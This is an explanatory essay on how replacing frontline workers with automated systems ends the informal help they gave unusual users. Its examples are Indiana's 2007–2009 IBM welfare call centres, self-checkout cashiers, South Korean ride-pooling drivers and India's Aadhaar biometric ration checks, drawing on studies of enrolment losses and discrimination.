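# When automation replaces workers who informally helped unusual users

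## What frontline workers do for people a service was not designed for

Welfare offices, shops, bus services and phone lines run on procedures, and no procedure fits everyone entitled to the service. Frontline workers, the employees who deal with the public directly and decide how rules apply to each person, often help people the procedures don't fit, in ways that aren't in their written instructions. When an organisation replaces these workers with software, that help can end without anyone deciding to end it.

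In *When the State Meets the Street*, the political theorist Zacka (2017) describes volunteering for eight months as a receptionist at an antipoverty agency in the north-eastern United States. On his first day he had to greet clients, ask whether they had an appointment, and show those who did to a second waiting room. The season for fuel assistance, a benefit that helps poor households heat their homes, was just starting, and that morning the office had stopped seeing people without an appointment. Most clients did not know this, and he later found out that many had taken time off work to come.

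Zacka turned people away one after another. When a man dragging two screaming children shouted at him, Zacka heard himself reply that he was just doing his job. Early in the afternoon, a case manager, whom he calls Paulina, came out to the reception area. She told him that one of her clients had not shown up, which happened all the time. If somebody came in without an appointment and Zacka thought they needed a case manager, he could come and find her, and she might be able to take care of them.

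No rule required Paulina to make that offer, and the policy at the time discouraged it. Her offer was an *informal accommodation*, meaning help or flexibility that a worker gives without a written rule requiring it. Informal accommodation reaches people who do not match a service's *assumed interface*, the way of communicating and behaving that its designers expect of users. At Zacka's agency that day, users were expected to have an appointment. Other services may expect clear speech, a working fingerprint or an email address. A *user outside the assumed interface* is a person entitled to the service who cannot use it in the expected way, either permanently, like a deaf person faced with a voice-only phone line, or on one occasion, like a client who had not heard about the new rule.

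Some services have a *fallback*, a second route to the same service, usually a person, for users whom the automated route fails. The staffed till beside a row of self-checkout machines is one. But having a person there is not enough. *Automated Discretion*, by Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens, retells the plot of Ken Loach's film *I, Daniel Blake*, in which an elderly carpenter who has had a heart attack cannot use a computer but has to complete most of his forms online. His case managers follow pre-programmed decision systems and do nothing about his particular circumstances. The film is fiction, and the paper uses it as a dramatic illustration of a trend.

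When there is no working fallback, the usual result is a *silent failure*, which leaves no complaint or error in the records, often because the user gave up. If one of the clients Zacka turned away had gone home and done without heating help, the agency would probably have had no record of it, because there would have been no application to refuse.

### Why the worker has something to decide

The standard account of these workers comes from the political scientist Michael Lipsky's *Toward a Theory of Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1969). It defines a street-level bureaucrat as a public employee who constantly meets citizens, works with a good deal of independence, and can affect those citizens' lives considerably. Lipsky's examples were police officers, teachers and lower-court judges. Their clients mostly have no choice about being clients. The workers have too little time, too few colleagues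 and too little information, and they face contradictory expectations, since the public wants them to treat everybody equally but also to treat each case on its merits.

Big-city judges with enormous backlogs develop routines and shortcuts, as do police officers and teachers. Lipsky (1980) gives the example of a police officer who breaks up a bar fight, has no time to find out who started it, and arrests both men. The statute contains none of these routines. Lipsky's book, *Street-Level Bureaucracy*, is famous for the conclusion that workers' decisions, routines and improvised devices "effectively become the public policies they carry out". At Zacka's agency, official policy barred walk-ins, but in practice people could walk in if a case manager had a free slot and the receptionist thought they needed it.

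A developer who automates a service from its written rules reproduces only part of it and may not know about the rest.

Some gaps in the rules are accidents that better drafting would close, but Zacka argues that others are not. Public services have to be efficient, fair, responsive to particular needs, and respectful, and these demands conflict in ways that nobody can settle before seeing the case. In his summary of the book for the website Rorotoko, he describes a common dilemma in which a worker can either go out of her way for a particularly disadvantaged client or offer only the level of service she could realistically repeat for everyone. A rule that required either choice in every case would often be wrong.

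Even jobs that seem routine enough to automate may involve some discretion. Zacka does not count toll collectors as street-level bureaucrats, because their discretion is so narrow that machines can replace them and often have, but he adds in a note that even a toll booth is less routine than it seems and leaves some room for discretion. Lipsky's theory concerns public employees, whereas a cashier or a company driver works for an employer with shareholders to satisfy, and a customer can sometimes go elsewhere. But such workers also deal with particular people whom a rule may not fit.

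### What software does with a case it has not met before

Alkhatib and Bernstein (2019), in *Street–Level Algorithms*, took Lipsky's idea and asked what changes when software makes the decision at the counter. They argue that software can adjust to an odd case only after deciding it. A classifier, a program that sorts cases into categories such as "allowed" and "forbidden", learns the line between the categories, called its decision boundary, from past examples. It sorts an odd case using the boundary it has already learned. If the result is wrong, the boundary moves only after somebody notices and supplies a correction and the program is retrained. A human official who meets the same case can stop, ask what the rule is for, and redraw the line *before* deciding.

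Facebook's ban on nudity shows how human moderators and software handle unusual cases differently. In 2008 mothers protested against the company's treatment of photographs of them breastfeeding, and Facebook changed its policy to allow such pictures. Its moderators then had to decide whether the policy covered photographs in which the baby was not actually feeding, or in which an older child, an adult or an animal was at the breast. They debated these cases as they came up, considering what each decision would imply for the next. By the time Alkhatib and Bernstein were writing, Facebook used trained software to detect nudity, and the software removed several of these kinds of photograph in accordance with its training. YouTube's software made a cruder mistake, cutting off advertising income from videos with words like "transgender" in the title. When the creators took the word out and changed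 nothing else, the videos earned money normally.

Alkhatib and Bernstein doubt that more training data would solve this problem for users outside the assumed interface, because each additional unusual trait makes a person's combination of traits rarer. A dataset ten or even a hundred times larger may contain only one more person with the same combination. Someone who is deaf, has no email address and has recently changed her name, for example, is still entitled to the service. Sending doubtful cases to a human is not enough either, because a classifier often gets a novel case wrong with high confidence, so the case would not be flagged for review.

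Part of this argument is out of date. Alkhatib and Bernstein assumed that software can revise its criteria only after a decision, though they acknowledged that future systems might reflect on an unusual case first. AI agents that run on large language models can now do something like this. If a user explains that she has no fixed address, the agent can work out, before it answers, why the service asks for one. The contrast between people and software therefore holds much better for a fingerprint matcher than for a conversational agent.

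Even a software agent that reasons well can make an exception only if its operator has given it the authority and tools to do so. Without them, it is in the same position as the case managers in Loach's film. The agent also has to receive the user's explanation, so good reasoning will not help a caller whose speech the software cannot transcribe.

### Drivers who carry out an automated dispatcher's decisions

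There is little direct evidence about what workers do for the public alongside an automated system, and most of it comes from interviews. *Frontstage Mediation Work*, a recent paper by Sohn, Kwak and colleagues (2026), reports interviews with 16 drivers at Shucle, a South Korean ride-pooling service that Hyundai Motor Group operates. People who have booked separately share a vehicle, and an AI system decides who rides together, the route, the order of stops and the arrival time each passenger sees. The drivers, who are employees of the operator, carry out its decisions with the passengers sitting behind them. Passengers can rate the ride afterwards, and the ratings count towards the driver's evaluation.

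Five of the drivers worked in Sejong and eleven in Paju, the two cities where Shucle started in 2021. They were 58 years old on average and had been in the job for about 15 months. The researchers held the interviews 18 to 22 months after the launch in each city, so that they would hear about settled habits and not teething troubles. Each interview lasted 40 to 60 minutes and began with the driver's daily routine. The researchers then grouped the incidents that the drivers described, without fixing the categories beforehand, and arrived at four practices:

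- **Anticipating.** Drivers judged in advance which decisions would cause trouble. One said that when a detour appeared on the screen he started watching the passenger in the rear-view mirror.
- **Absorbing.** They took the anger for delays they had not caused. One apologised as if he were the one who was late, because otherwise passengers would delete the app and never return.
- **Translating.** They explained decisions whose reasons they could not see, by piecing together something plausible: another passenger has joined, or this is the most efficient route overall.
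- **Recalibrating.** They changed how they carried a decision out, for example by taking a shortcut or by letting someone off near the designated stop instead of at it.

The dispatch system was working as its designers intended, so none of this was repair work. A detour that made sense for the vehicle as a whole was unwelcome to the person inside it.

Sohn and colleagues report that this informal help leaves no trace in performance metrics, system logs or formal job descriptions. A log might show that a driver stopped in the wrong place but not why, so a favour to a passenger can look like disobedience. The researchers interviewed drivers but did not analyse Hyundai's data, so the claim rests on the drivers' accounts. Still, a record of routes and stops probably would not include a driver's glance in the mirror. If the finding holds more widely, a company that checks its records before removing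 drivers will miss most of what they did for passengers.

The study concerns passengers in general, so it is not evidence that Shucle's drivers helped people with disabilities. But a driver who stops closer to the door does the same thing for an impatient passenger as for one who cannot walk far, and the log would show only a deviation in both cases.

Not everything the drivers did for passengers helped them. Some took risks to make up for delays the system had caused, and one said, "I just start speeding to make up for the lost time". Drivers' improvised explanations could also be wrong, since they had no access to the real ones. Sohn and colleagues accept that such unsupported work can damage consistency, accountability and fairness, but they warn against making it another thing for employers to measure. They would rather have operators rethink who has to explain a decision and who may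 depart from it. They leave open who, or what, will deal with the passenger's reaction when driverless taxis and delivery robots replace the driver.

### Cashiers beside the self-checkout machine

Self-checkout does not entirely remove the worker. Moradi, Levy and Cheyre (2024), in *Pseudo-Automation*, point out that the machine automates little, because untrained, unpaid customers do most of the scanning and bagging. They interviewed 22 current and former cashiers in 15 US states who had all worked with both self-checkout and ordinary tills in the same store. They recruited the first ten through a workers' rights organisation and an online forum for disgruntled retail staff. Because these cashiers might be unusually hostile to the machines, the researchers recruited twelve more through a Facebook advertisement, and noticed no meaningful difference between the two groups.

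Self-checkout machines stop for ordinary reasons. A customer shifts a bag and triggers the weight sensor, changes her mind about an item, or buys alcohol and has to prove her age. Each time, an employee who is now watching four or more machines has to help. "I can only be with one customer at a time", said one employee, who described managers wanting people to move through quickly. The manager of a small convenience store asked for a replacement for a retired colleague and got a self-checkout machine instead, which his general manager jokingly called his third employee.

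The cashiers' work also became heavier, because customers with a few simple items went to the machines while those with large or complicated purchases queued for a cashier. In some stores managers timed the transactions, and the people waiting in line grew impatient. Moradi and colleagues were studying cashiers and did not look separately at disabled or elderly shoppers. But anyone who cannot work the machine has to use the staffed till, and by their account it has become harder to take one's time there. In one rural Pennsylvania store with older customers, a cashier said that most of the time nobody wanted to use the machines.

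The cashiers also had two ways to avoid confrontation over suspected theft. Moradi and colleagues call one *scapegoating*, in which the attendant blamed the machine when it flagged a possible theft. A manager at a health-food store would run after a customer who had left without paying and tell him that his card had not gone through. The manager could do this without knowing whether the customer had meant to steal, and someone who had misread the screen could come back and pay without being accused. The other, *hyperservicing*, is less kind than it looks, because workers kept offering a suspect help until he understood that they were watching him.

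Scapegoating the machine works because everybody knows it makes mistakes. Moradi and colleagues suggest that more accurate machines could therefore make these encounters *more* hostile, since workers would lose that excuse and people would take the alert as true. This is conjecture, and they also see a case for the opposite, since fewer false alarms would mean fewer confrontations. Their sample leans towards people who stayed in the job, as 20 of the 22 were working as cashiers at the time. They did not hear from customers, who might have described the same kindness differently.

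### The case against relying on discretion

Workers who are free to help people can also choose whom to help. One driver stops closer to the door, while another refuses to take a passenger with a guide dog. Lipsky wrote that street-level bureaucrats at their worst give in to favouritism and stereotyping. Alkhatib and Bernstein make a similar point about the officials they compare with algorithms, and add that exceptions tend to go to people who ask for them, which women do less often than men. Zacka noticed the problem within hours, when he felt drawn to drop everything for a man who was shouting and then wondered about the people who had stayed quiet.

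For *Racial Discrimination in Local Public Services*, Giulietti, Tonin and Vlassopoulos (2017) sent 19,079 emails to local public offices across the United States in the spring of 2015. Each email contained an easy question about opening hours or a routine matter, such as which documents a parent needs to enrol a son in school. The researchers assigned the sender's name at random. About half the offices received emails from Jake Mueller or Greg Walsh, names that Americans read as white, and the rest from DeShawn Jackson or Tyrone Washington, names they read as black.

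The white-sounding senders got a reply in 71.66 per cent of cases and the black-sounding senders in 67.96 per cent. Among the replies, 73.5 per cent of those to white names greeted the sender by name or with a salutation, against 67.9 per cent of those to black names. The gap in replies varied a good deal by office:

| Type of office | Emails sent | Replies overall | Gap against black names, in percentage points |
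|---|---|---|---|
| School districts | 9,873 | 74.8% | 3.5 |
| Libraries | 4,894 | 67.0% | 4.1 |
| Sheriffs | 1,836 | 49.8% | 7.4 |
| County treasurers | 1,129 | 71.8% | 4.0 (could be chance) |
| Job centres | 731 | 72.5% | none |
| County clerks | 616 | 64.9% | 1.6 (could be chance) |

To test whether officials were reacting to class rather than race, perhaps expecting a poorer sender to need more of their time, Giulietti and colleagues emailed the same offices again six weeks later and signed every email as a real estate agent. They also examined whether the gap depended on the recipient's likely race. Both tests suggested that prejudice was an important cause. The researchers acknowledge that an unanswered email is not a refusal of service, and a sheriff's assistant may read the sheriff's mail. But answering a stranger's simple question is close to the kind of small help discussed here,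 and a supervisor is unlikely to notice when an official doesn't bother.

About three in ten of the emails in these results got no answer, including 28 per cent of those from senders with white-sounding names. Human offices often fail people silently, so any comparison with software should start from that rate rather than assume that clerks always reply.

An automatic reply with the opening hours would have closed the racial gap in this experiment, and most of the general one, for everyone able to write an email, but it would not have helped a parent who cannot write one. An organisation can therefore become more consistent towards people who can use the interface it assumes while becoming less accessible to people who cannot. Automation does not guarantee consistency either. Alkhatib and Bernstein cite bail-recommendation software that recommended against bail disproportionately more often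 for black men than for white men.

Zacka takes the dangers of discretion seriously but thinks trying to abolish it is a mistake. Safeguards such as appeals, transparency and penalties rule out some actions, but somebody still has to decide which of the many permitted ones is best. So he asks what makes people decide well. He argues that under pressure, workers drift into one of three narrow attitudes: indifference, zeal for enforcing rules, or devotion to some clients at the expense of the rest. He had felt the pull of all three on his first morning. His remedies include personal habits and management practices, but they depend heavily on colleagues of different temperaments, who notice what the others have stopped seeing. A single AI system that takes every call lacks this check unless its operator deliberately provides a substitute.

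This is a good argument that judgement is unavoidable, but it is less clear that frontline workers have to be the ones exercising it. Zacka describes research on "screen-level" bureaucracy, in which officials enter forms into a program that decides for them, and "system-level" bureaucracy, in which officials work on the algorithms instead of handling cases. He warns against treating either as inevitable. In both, discretion moves to whoever designs the system. A designer who chooses a phone line that works only for clear speech has made a discretionary decision about every caller with a speech impairment, without meeting any of them.

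## Indiana replaces welfare caseworkers with call centres, 2007–2009

In October 2007 Indiana began moving welfare claimants away from local caseworkers and onto a website, a freephone number and call centres. IBM and its partners ran the new system under a ten-year, $1.3 billion contract. The governor, Mitch Daniels, had described the old system as "plagued by high error rates, fraud, wasted dollars", and officials expected the change to cut costs and make applying easier. Caseworkers' personal relationships with claimants made informal accommodation possible, but officials thought these relationships invited fraud, as Wu and Meyer (2023) report in *Certification and Recertification in Welfare Programs*. In one case a caseworker had colluded with members of an Indianapolis church to take $62,000 in food stamps and cash.

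The contract covered the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), which provides food stamps; Temporary Assistance for Needy Families (TANF), which pays cash to poor families with children; and Medicaid, which pays the medical costs of people on low incomes. Applicants have to prove that they qualify, and recipients have to prove it again at regular intervals, which is called recertification. In Indiana, recertification was required every six months for TANF, every six to twelve months for SNAP and every twelve months for Medicaid.

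### What happened to a missing document

Before the change, each claimant had an assigned caseworker. *Perdue v. Murphy*, a 2010 decision of the Court of Appeals of Indiana, recounts that the caseworker held the interviews, processed changes, answered questions and sorted out problems, usually with the claimant's paper file to hand. A claimant who had forgotten a bank statement could ring or visit the caseworker, who knew the case and could check the file for an earlier copy or say what else would be accepted.

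In March 2007 about 70 per cent of the welfare agency's staff became employees of a contractor working with IBM. People still answered the phones, and the state still made the final decision on each claim. But staff now took tasks from a computerised queue, and a claimant who rang twice spoke to two different people.

In the new system, the agency's computer scheduled a phone interview, after which the claimant received a form with boxes ticked for the kinds of proof required, such as a bank statement. She sent in her documents with her Social Security number on each, and an employee scanned them and attached them to her electronic file. If the file was still incomplete at the deadline, the agency refused the claim or stopped the benefit. It then sent a letter with a standard reason, such as "failure to cooperate in establishing eligibility", without specifying which document was missing.

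The court cites an estimate that 1.2 per cent of the documents received remained unindexed, meaning that nobody had matched them to a file. According to the ACLU, the civil liberties organisation that sued over the system, the agency could ask for as many as 20 to 30 documents and would reject an application if one was missing. If each document had an independent 1.2 per cent chance of being lost, the chance of losing at least one would be 21 per cent for a claimant who sent 20 documents and 30 per cent for one who sent 30. Documents were probably often lost together, as when a whole fax disappeared, so the losses would have affected fewer claimants than this. But the backlog also grew. Wu and Meyer cite figures of about 11,000 unprocessed documents in December 2007 and nearly 283,000 lost ones by early 2009.

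Sheila Perdue had severe nerve damage in both ears and could hear only a little over the phone, according to Quimbee's summary of her later court case, *Perdue v. Gargano*. She had received food stamps and Medicaid for years when the agency told her to renew them by phone interview. The political scientist Virginia Eubanks describes what happened next in an article excerpted in Boing Boing's *Algorithmic guilt* (2015). Before the change, Eubanks writes, Perdue would have gone to her local caseworker and explained the problem. Instead, she asked for an interview in person, and the agency refused. She took her paperwork to a help centre, where staff referred her to the website and would not help her with the online forms. She filled them in as well as she could and, according to the ACLU of Indiana's *Indiana Supreme Court ruling provides neediest Hoosiers*, believed she had done her best to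 supply every document. The agency then cut her off for failure to cooperate.

Perdue could never use the system in the way it required, but some people were unable to only temporarily. *caseworkers vs computers* (Eubanks, 2013) mentions a nun who tried repeatedly to reschedule a phone interview, then missed it because she was playing the church organ. An eighty-year-old woman lost her Medicaid because she did not ring the eligibility line while she was in hospital with heart failure.

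The agency's records of such failures were misleading. It could use the same code, "failure to cooperate", for claimants who ignored its letters and claimants whose faxes the document centre had lost. Anyone checking the codes would have concluded that the claimants were at fault.

The contractors also had little reason to look further. Wu and Meyer, drawing on a later book by Eubanks, report that call-centre workers who had fallen behind sometimes recommended refusing claims early to make their work look timely. Eubanks points out that if a claimant appealed, the state, not IBM, had to pay for the hearing. Appeals were also a poor fallback for claimants because they took so long. Omega Young, who had cancer, spent a year fighting to get her benefits back. According to New America's *Dismantling the Digital Poorhouse*, she won on 2 March 2009, the day after she died.

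### Comparing counties with and without the new system

Stories like these do not show how many people lost benefits. Nor would a simple count of recipients, because the Great Recession was raising enrolment across the state while the new system was lowering it.

Wu and Meyer could separate the two because IBM never finished the rollout. It introduced the system in 12 counties in October 2007, 27 more in March 2008 and another 20 in May. The state stopped the rollout in January 2009 because the system performed badly. By then it covered 59 of the 92 counties, with 48 per cent of the state's welfare caseload, while Indianapolis and several other large places still had the old arrangements.

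The method is called *difference-in-differences*. It compares the change in enrolment in IBM's counties with the change over the same months in the others. If enrolment had risen by 20 per cent in the other counties but by only 8 per cent in IBM's, then IBM's counties would have 10 per cent fewer recipients than expected, since 1.08 divided by 1.20 is 0.90. In its basic form, Wu and Meyer's equation is:

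log(*y*<sub>ct</sub>) = *μ*<sub>c</sub> + *λ*<sub>t</sub> + *δD*<sub>ct</sub> + *βX*<sub>ct</sub> + *ε*<sub>ct</sub>

Here *y* is the number of recipients in county *c* in month *t*. *μ* controls for lasting differences between counties, such as the IBM counties being poorer and more rural, and *λ* controls for statewide events in a given month, such as a recession. *X* covers changes in each county's population, and *ε* is the remaining error. *D* switches from 0 to 1 when IBM's system arrives in the county, so *δ* is the effect of the system. Wu and Meyer left out the two most populous counties, which had little in common with any that the system reached.

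These findings assume that enrolment in the two groups of counties would have moved in parallel if IBM had never arrived. Wu and Meyer could only check this indirectly. SNAP enrolment in the two groups had moved closely together for the previous 18 years, and unemployment followed similar paths in both during the recession. The results changed little when they left out 26 counties that had severe floods in 2008, or when they added counties just across the state border to the comparison.

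They also looked at programmes that IBM did not handle, where the system should have had no effect. Enrolment in Social Security and Medicare barely moved. Free and reduced-price school meals fell by 2 to 3 per cent, which could be chance. Supplemental Security Income (SSI), a federal benefit for poor people who are elderly or disabled, fell by a similar amount, but that drop was statistically significant. It may mean that IBM's counties were already drifting away from the others. Such a drift would be too small to matter much for SNAP or TANF, but it would be about as large as the whole estimated effect on Medicaid.

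| Programme | Time between renewals | Enrolment one year after IBM's arrival | Enrolment six years after |
|---|---|---|---|
| TANF | 6 months | 24% lower | No difference |
| SNAP | 6 to 12 months | 15% lower | 3% lower (could be chance) |
| Medicaid | 12 months | 4% lower | 2% lower |

The six-year figures come from about four years after IBM's system ended. Wu and Meyer think TANF recovered because it has time limits, so most people affected by IBM's system would have left by then anyway. The lasting loss in Medicaid is less certain than it looks in the table. IBM's system reached whole regions at once, and when Wu and Meyer allow for this in their margins of error, the Medicaid results are no longer statistically significant.

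Enrolment fell more in some programmes than others mainly because people had to renew some benefits more often, and each renewal was another chance for a document to go missing. About 31,500 people in IBM's counties were receiving TANF, SNAP and Medicaid just before the rollout. Over the next three years the system reduced this group's TANF enrolment by 10 per cent and its SNAP enrolment by 4.5 per cent, but its Medicaid enrolment by only about 0.5 per cent, which could be chance. These were the same people, so differences in how well they coped with forms or phones cannot explain the gap.

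### People lost at application and people lost at renewal

Wu and Meyer linked the welfare records to tax records from before the rollout to see who the missing people were. For SNAP, they compared people joining and leaving in IBM's counties with what would be expected from the other counties. People who joined had incomes 8.9 per cent lower than expected and were 6.7 per cent more likely to live in a household with a disabled member, so the people missing at application were mostly better off than the usual applicant. But people who left were also poorer than expected, by 7.9 per cent, and 5.1 per cent more likely to have a disabled household member, so the system was removing needier people at renewal.

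Wu and Meyer suggest that paperwork drives away the people who need a benefit least, because they don't find the benefit worth the trouble, and those who need it most, because they can't manage the paperwork. People with little need tend to give up at the application, so few reach a renewal, while people who depend on a benefit for years have to renew it repeatedly.

A study that looked only at everyone receiving SNAP would have missed this. On average, recipients in IBM's counties became slightly poorer and more often disabled, which looks as if the system was directing food stamps to the right people. Some invented numbers show how that can happen:

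| | Ordinary year | Year with the new system |
|---|---|---|
| Recipients at the start | 100, of whom 30 disabled | 100, of whom 30 disabled |
| Leave | 20, of whom 4 disabled | 25, of whom 6 disabled |
| Join | 20, of whom 4 disabled | 10, of whom 3 disabled |
| Recipients at the end | 100, of whom 30 disabled | 85, of whom 27 disabled |
| Share disabled at the end | 30% | 32% |

The share of recipients who are disabled rises because so many people without disabilities fail to join, even though fewer disabled people receive the benefit and more of them lose it during the year.

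Some people who failed to enrol in SNAP were probably not entitled to it. Reducing fraud had been one of the state's aims, and overpayments in Indiana fell sharply after 2008 compared with the rest of the country. This counts in the system's favour, but it does little to justify what happened at renewal.

The pattern is clearest for SNAP and noisier for the other two programmes. One Medicaid result at the application stage goes in the opposite direction, with the share of new recipients who had a disabled household member falling by about one percentage point, from 12 per cent. None of these records identify people who could not hear on the phone or use a website, so income and disability are rough stand-ins for being unable to use the phone and web interface.

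### How much was due to losing the caseworker?

Wu and Meyer blame too little personal help, a lower tolerance for mistakes, and delays and faults at overwhelmed call centres. Their method cannot measure how much each contributed, because all three reached a county at the same time. Separating them would require counties that kept their caseworkers but sent documents to IBM, or counties with well-run call centres and no caseworkers, and Indiana had neither.

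Some of the damage came from poor execution. Tens of thousands of calls went unanswered, and many operators had too little training. IBM also made claimants resubmit documents that the state held only on paper, which a more careful changeover could have avoided.

The timing supports the same conclusion. SNAP enrolment began to recover around July 2009, when the state and IBM agreed on a plan to fix the system, and the recovery slowed after the contract ended that December. If the loss of caseworkers had been the whole problem, one would expect the opposite. This is weak evidence, though, because many of those returning may have recently lost their benefits and reapplied.

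Small obstacles can also make people lose their benefits when nothing has been outsourced. Homonoff and Somerville (2021), in *Program Recertification Costs*, studied SNAP recipients whose renewal interviews fell on different dates. Those with later dates had less time to reschedule a missed interview, which cut successful renewals by 22 per cent. Most of the people who lost benefits as a result soon got them back, but a quarter stayed off SNAP for more than a year.

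The drop in SSI is the best sign that the caseworkers themselves mattered. IBM's errors and queues could not directly affect that benefit, because the Social Security Administration handles it separately. Wu and Meyer suggest that claimants had been hearing about other programmes from their caseworkers. If so, caseworkers were giving help that a contract for processing SNAP, TANF and Medicaid claims would not have listed. But the drop was small, and the counties may have been on different trends anyway.

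The causes also made each other worse. A lost fax does much less harm when somebody who knows the claimant notices that it is missing. The 15 per cent fall in SNAP probably reflects both the loss of caseworkers and the poor running of the system that replaced them. A well-run system would have lost fewer people, but it would still have failed Perdue if it had required a phone interview.

### The lawsuits and the replacement

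Indiana ended the contract in December 2009, and the state and IBM sued each other. In 2012 the trial judge blamed both, citing "misguided government policy and overzealous corporate ambition", as the Indianapolis Business Journal reported in *Indiana can't collect on IBM welfare lawsuit, judge rules*. He found that the state had not proved a serious enough breach of contract. The state's Supreme Court disagreed in 2016. According to the Indiana Office of Court Services' summary of *State v. International Business Machines Corp* (2016), IBM had consistently missed targets for timeliness, and the recession and natural disasters did not excuse this because the contract gave IBM ways to deal with them. After deducting what the state owed IBM, the courts ordered the company to pay about $78 million.

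The "hybrid" system that replaced IBM's moved decisions back to local offices and gave claimants more in-person contact with staff. It needed more staff and space, and $125 million of the state's damages, before deductions, was for the extra cost of moving to it. In the Indiana Supreme Court's *International Business Machines Corporation v. State of Indiana* (2019), one judge objected that IBM had never agreed to provide such a system and should not have to pay for it as if it had. The state also claimed that the hybrid saved money. According to a press release quoted in the Indiana Daily Student's *Ind to pay IBM 12 million for contract termination* (2012), staying with IBM's system would have cost $61 million more that year. Both claims could be true if the hybrid was expensive to set up but cheaper to run.

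The ACLU sued on behalf of Perdue and other claimants. In *Perdue v. Gargano* (2012), the Indiana Supreme Court ruled that the "failure to cooperate" letters were unconstitutional because they did not explain what the individual claimant had failed to do. It adopted a federal appeals court's reasoning that people tend to assume a government agency's calculations are correct, so mistakes go uncorrected unless the agency gives its reasons. The trial judge had ordered the agency to give Perdue a caseworker or similar help before it could cut her off again for failing to cooperate. The Supreme Court agreed that she was entitled to reasonable accommodations for her disability, but held that these did not necessarily include a caseworker.

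## Fingerprint and face checks that some people cannot pass

Indiana's claimants lost benefits over missing documents and phone interviews. In India's food ration shops, customers must press a finger on a scanner before the shopkeeper hands over subsidised grain. If the scan does not match the government's record, a customer may go home with nothing, even if the shopkeeper has known her for years.

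### How a biometric check works

A biometric check compares part of a person's body with a record made earlier, at *enrolment*. India's national identity system, Aadhaar, gives each resident a number and stores ten fingerprints and scans of both irises, as *Benchmarking Fast Data Platforms for the Aadhaar Biometric Database* (2015) describes. At the shop, a scanner takes a fresh sample to compare with the stored record. Face recognition software usually turns each picture into a list of 512 numbers and compares the lists, according to *Biometric Based Authentication* (2026), an explainer from CaraComp, which sells such software.

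Two scans of the same finger are never identical, so the system gives each comparison a *matching score*, and the operator sets the *threshold* for passing. A *false rejection* occurs when a genuine user scores below the threshold. A higher threshold stops more impostors but also turns away more genuine users. Many face checks add *liveness detection*, a separate test of whether the camera is pointing at a living person rather than a photograph. Someone can fail this test even if her face matches.

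According to *A Comprehensive Survey of Aadhar and Security Issues* (2020), Aadhaar returns only a yes or no to a shop's query. A "no" does not show whether the customer is a widow with worn fingertips or a thief using her card.

### Why trying again does not help everyone

About 6.5 per cent of Aadhaar biometric checks fail, or about 20.3 million of the roughly 312 million attempted each month, according to Policy Circle's *Aadhaar authentication failures trigger an invisible exclusion crisis*. One person can account for several failures, so the number of people locked out depends on how the failures are spread, but the article treats them as 20 million people.

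If a person fails each attempt with probability *p*, she fails four in a row with probability *p*<sup>4</sup>. Two invented populations of a million people, both with an average failure rate of 6.5 per cent, come out very differently:

| | Everyone alike | A few people with unreadable fingers |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of failing one attempt | 6.5% for everybody | 2% for 950,000 people, 92% for 50,000 |
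| Average failure rate | 6.5% | 6.5% |
| People who fail four times running | 18 | About 35,800 |

Real failures tend to recur for the same people. Years of manual labour wear down the ridges of a fingertip, and age makes them harder to scan. The ridges will be just as worn on the next attempt, or next month. Some face checks require the user to blink, which a person whose eyelids don't close cannot do however often she tries.

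Retrying helps people whose problem is temporary, such as a badly placed finger. Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar (2022), in *Integrating Biometric Authentication in India's Welfare Programs*, cite evidence from Rajasthan that fewer than a quarter of beneficiaries passed on the first attempt but about 96 per cent passed within four, leaving about 4 per cent who still had not passed. The first-attempt figure is hard to reconcile with the national rate and may include machine or connection failures.

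### The trial in Jharkhand's ration shops

In 2016 the state of Jharkhand began putting fingerprint scanners in the shops that distribute subsidised food. The economists Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar worked with the state to turn the rollout into a randomised trial. A lottery decided which of 132 subdistricts would get the machines first and which last. They then carried out more than 14,000 household surveys and matched the answers to ration-card records.

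In the first stage, customers had to pass the check, but the state kept sending each shop the same amount of grain. On average, households received the same amount of food as before. *Leakage*, the gap between what people were entitled to and what they received, was around 20 per cent with or without the machines. But customers made more wasted trips to the shop.

Households whose ration cards had no linked Aadhaar number received about 10 per cent less. Roughly 23 per cent of beneficiaries were in this position when the state imposed the check, so their loss would lower the overall average by only about 2 per cent. A smaller survey by the economist Jean Drèze and colleagues, which Muralidharan and colleagues review, found that 7 per cent of Jharkhand households had no member with an Aadhaar number. These were mainly elderly couples and widows living alone.

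Leakage did not fall, because a fingerprint check confirms only the customer's identity. A dealer can scan a genuine customer's finger and still give her less grain than she is due.

The second stage, which the researchers call reconciliation, began in July 2017. If a shop's machine had recorded sales of 70 kilograms out of 100, the state would send only 70 the next month. The value of the rice and wheat the state sent out fell by 31 per cent in the first month. Muralidharan and colleagues estimate that about 70 per cent of this drop was reduced leakage and the other 30 per cent was a loss to legitimate beneficiaries. The chance that a household received no rice or wheat rose by ten percentage points.

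Part of the damage came from the state's assumption that dealers still had all the grain left over from the previous eight to ten months. Much of it had probably gone to the black market or spoilt, so many shops had too little to hand out. After complaints from dealers and customers, the state suspended reconciliation and later brought it back in an improved form. The published version of the study, *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs* (Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar, 2025), estimates that 1.5 to 2 million legitimate beneficiaries lost access at some point.

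In their rejoinder, Ideas for India's *Balancing corruption and exclusion*, Drèze and his co-authors object that summaries of the trial suggest experimental evidence of lower leakage when there is none. They are right about the lottery, which found no reduction. Reconciliation began everywhere at once, so it had no untouched comparison group. Muralidharan and colleagues instead compared rice and wheat with goods that reconciliation did not cover, and shops that had had their machines for longer with those that had got them more recently. This evidence is reasonable but weaker than a lottery would provide, and the same is true of the estimate of how much food legitimate customers lost in the second stage.

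### The earlier trial in Andhra Pradesh

Biometric checks had gone much better in Andhra Pradesh a few years before. Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar (2016), in *Building State Capacity*, randomised the order in which 157 subdistricts, with 19 million people, received biometric smartcards between 2010 and 2012. People used the cards to collect wages from a public employment scheme and pensions for elderly, widowed or disabled people. To collect a payment, the holder put the card into a reader operated by a bank's local agent, and the reader picked one of the holder's ten fingers at random to scan. If the scan matched the record on the card, the agent paid the cash and the reader printed a receipt.

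Workers on the employment scheme spent 22 fewer minutes collecting each payment and got their money about six to ten days sooner. Their weekly earnings from the scheme rose by 24 per cent while the state spent no more, because officials were pocketing less. Estimated leakage was about 18 per cent, compared with 31 per cent in places without the cards, though the exact size of that fall is uncertain.

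The researchers found no sign that people had lost access. The share of households doing paid work on the scheme was seven percentage points higher than the 42 per cent in the comparison areas. They also looked for vulnerable groups that had lost out and found none, but they did not separately follow people whose fingers would not scan.

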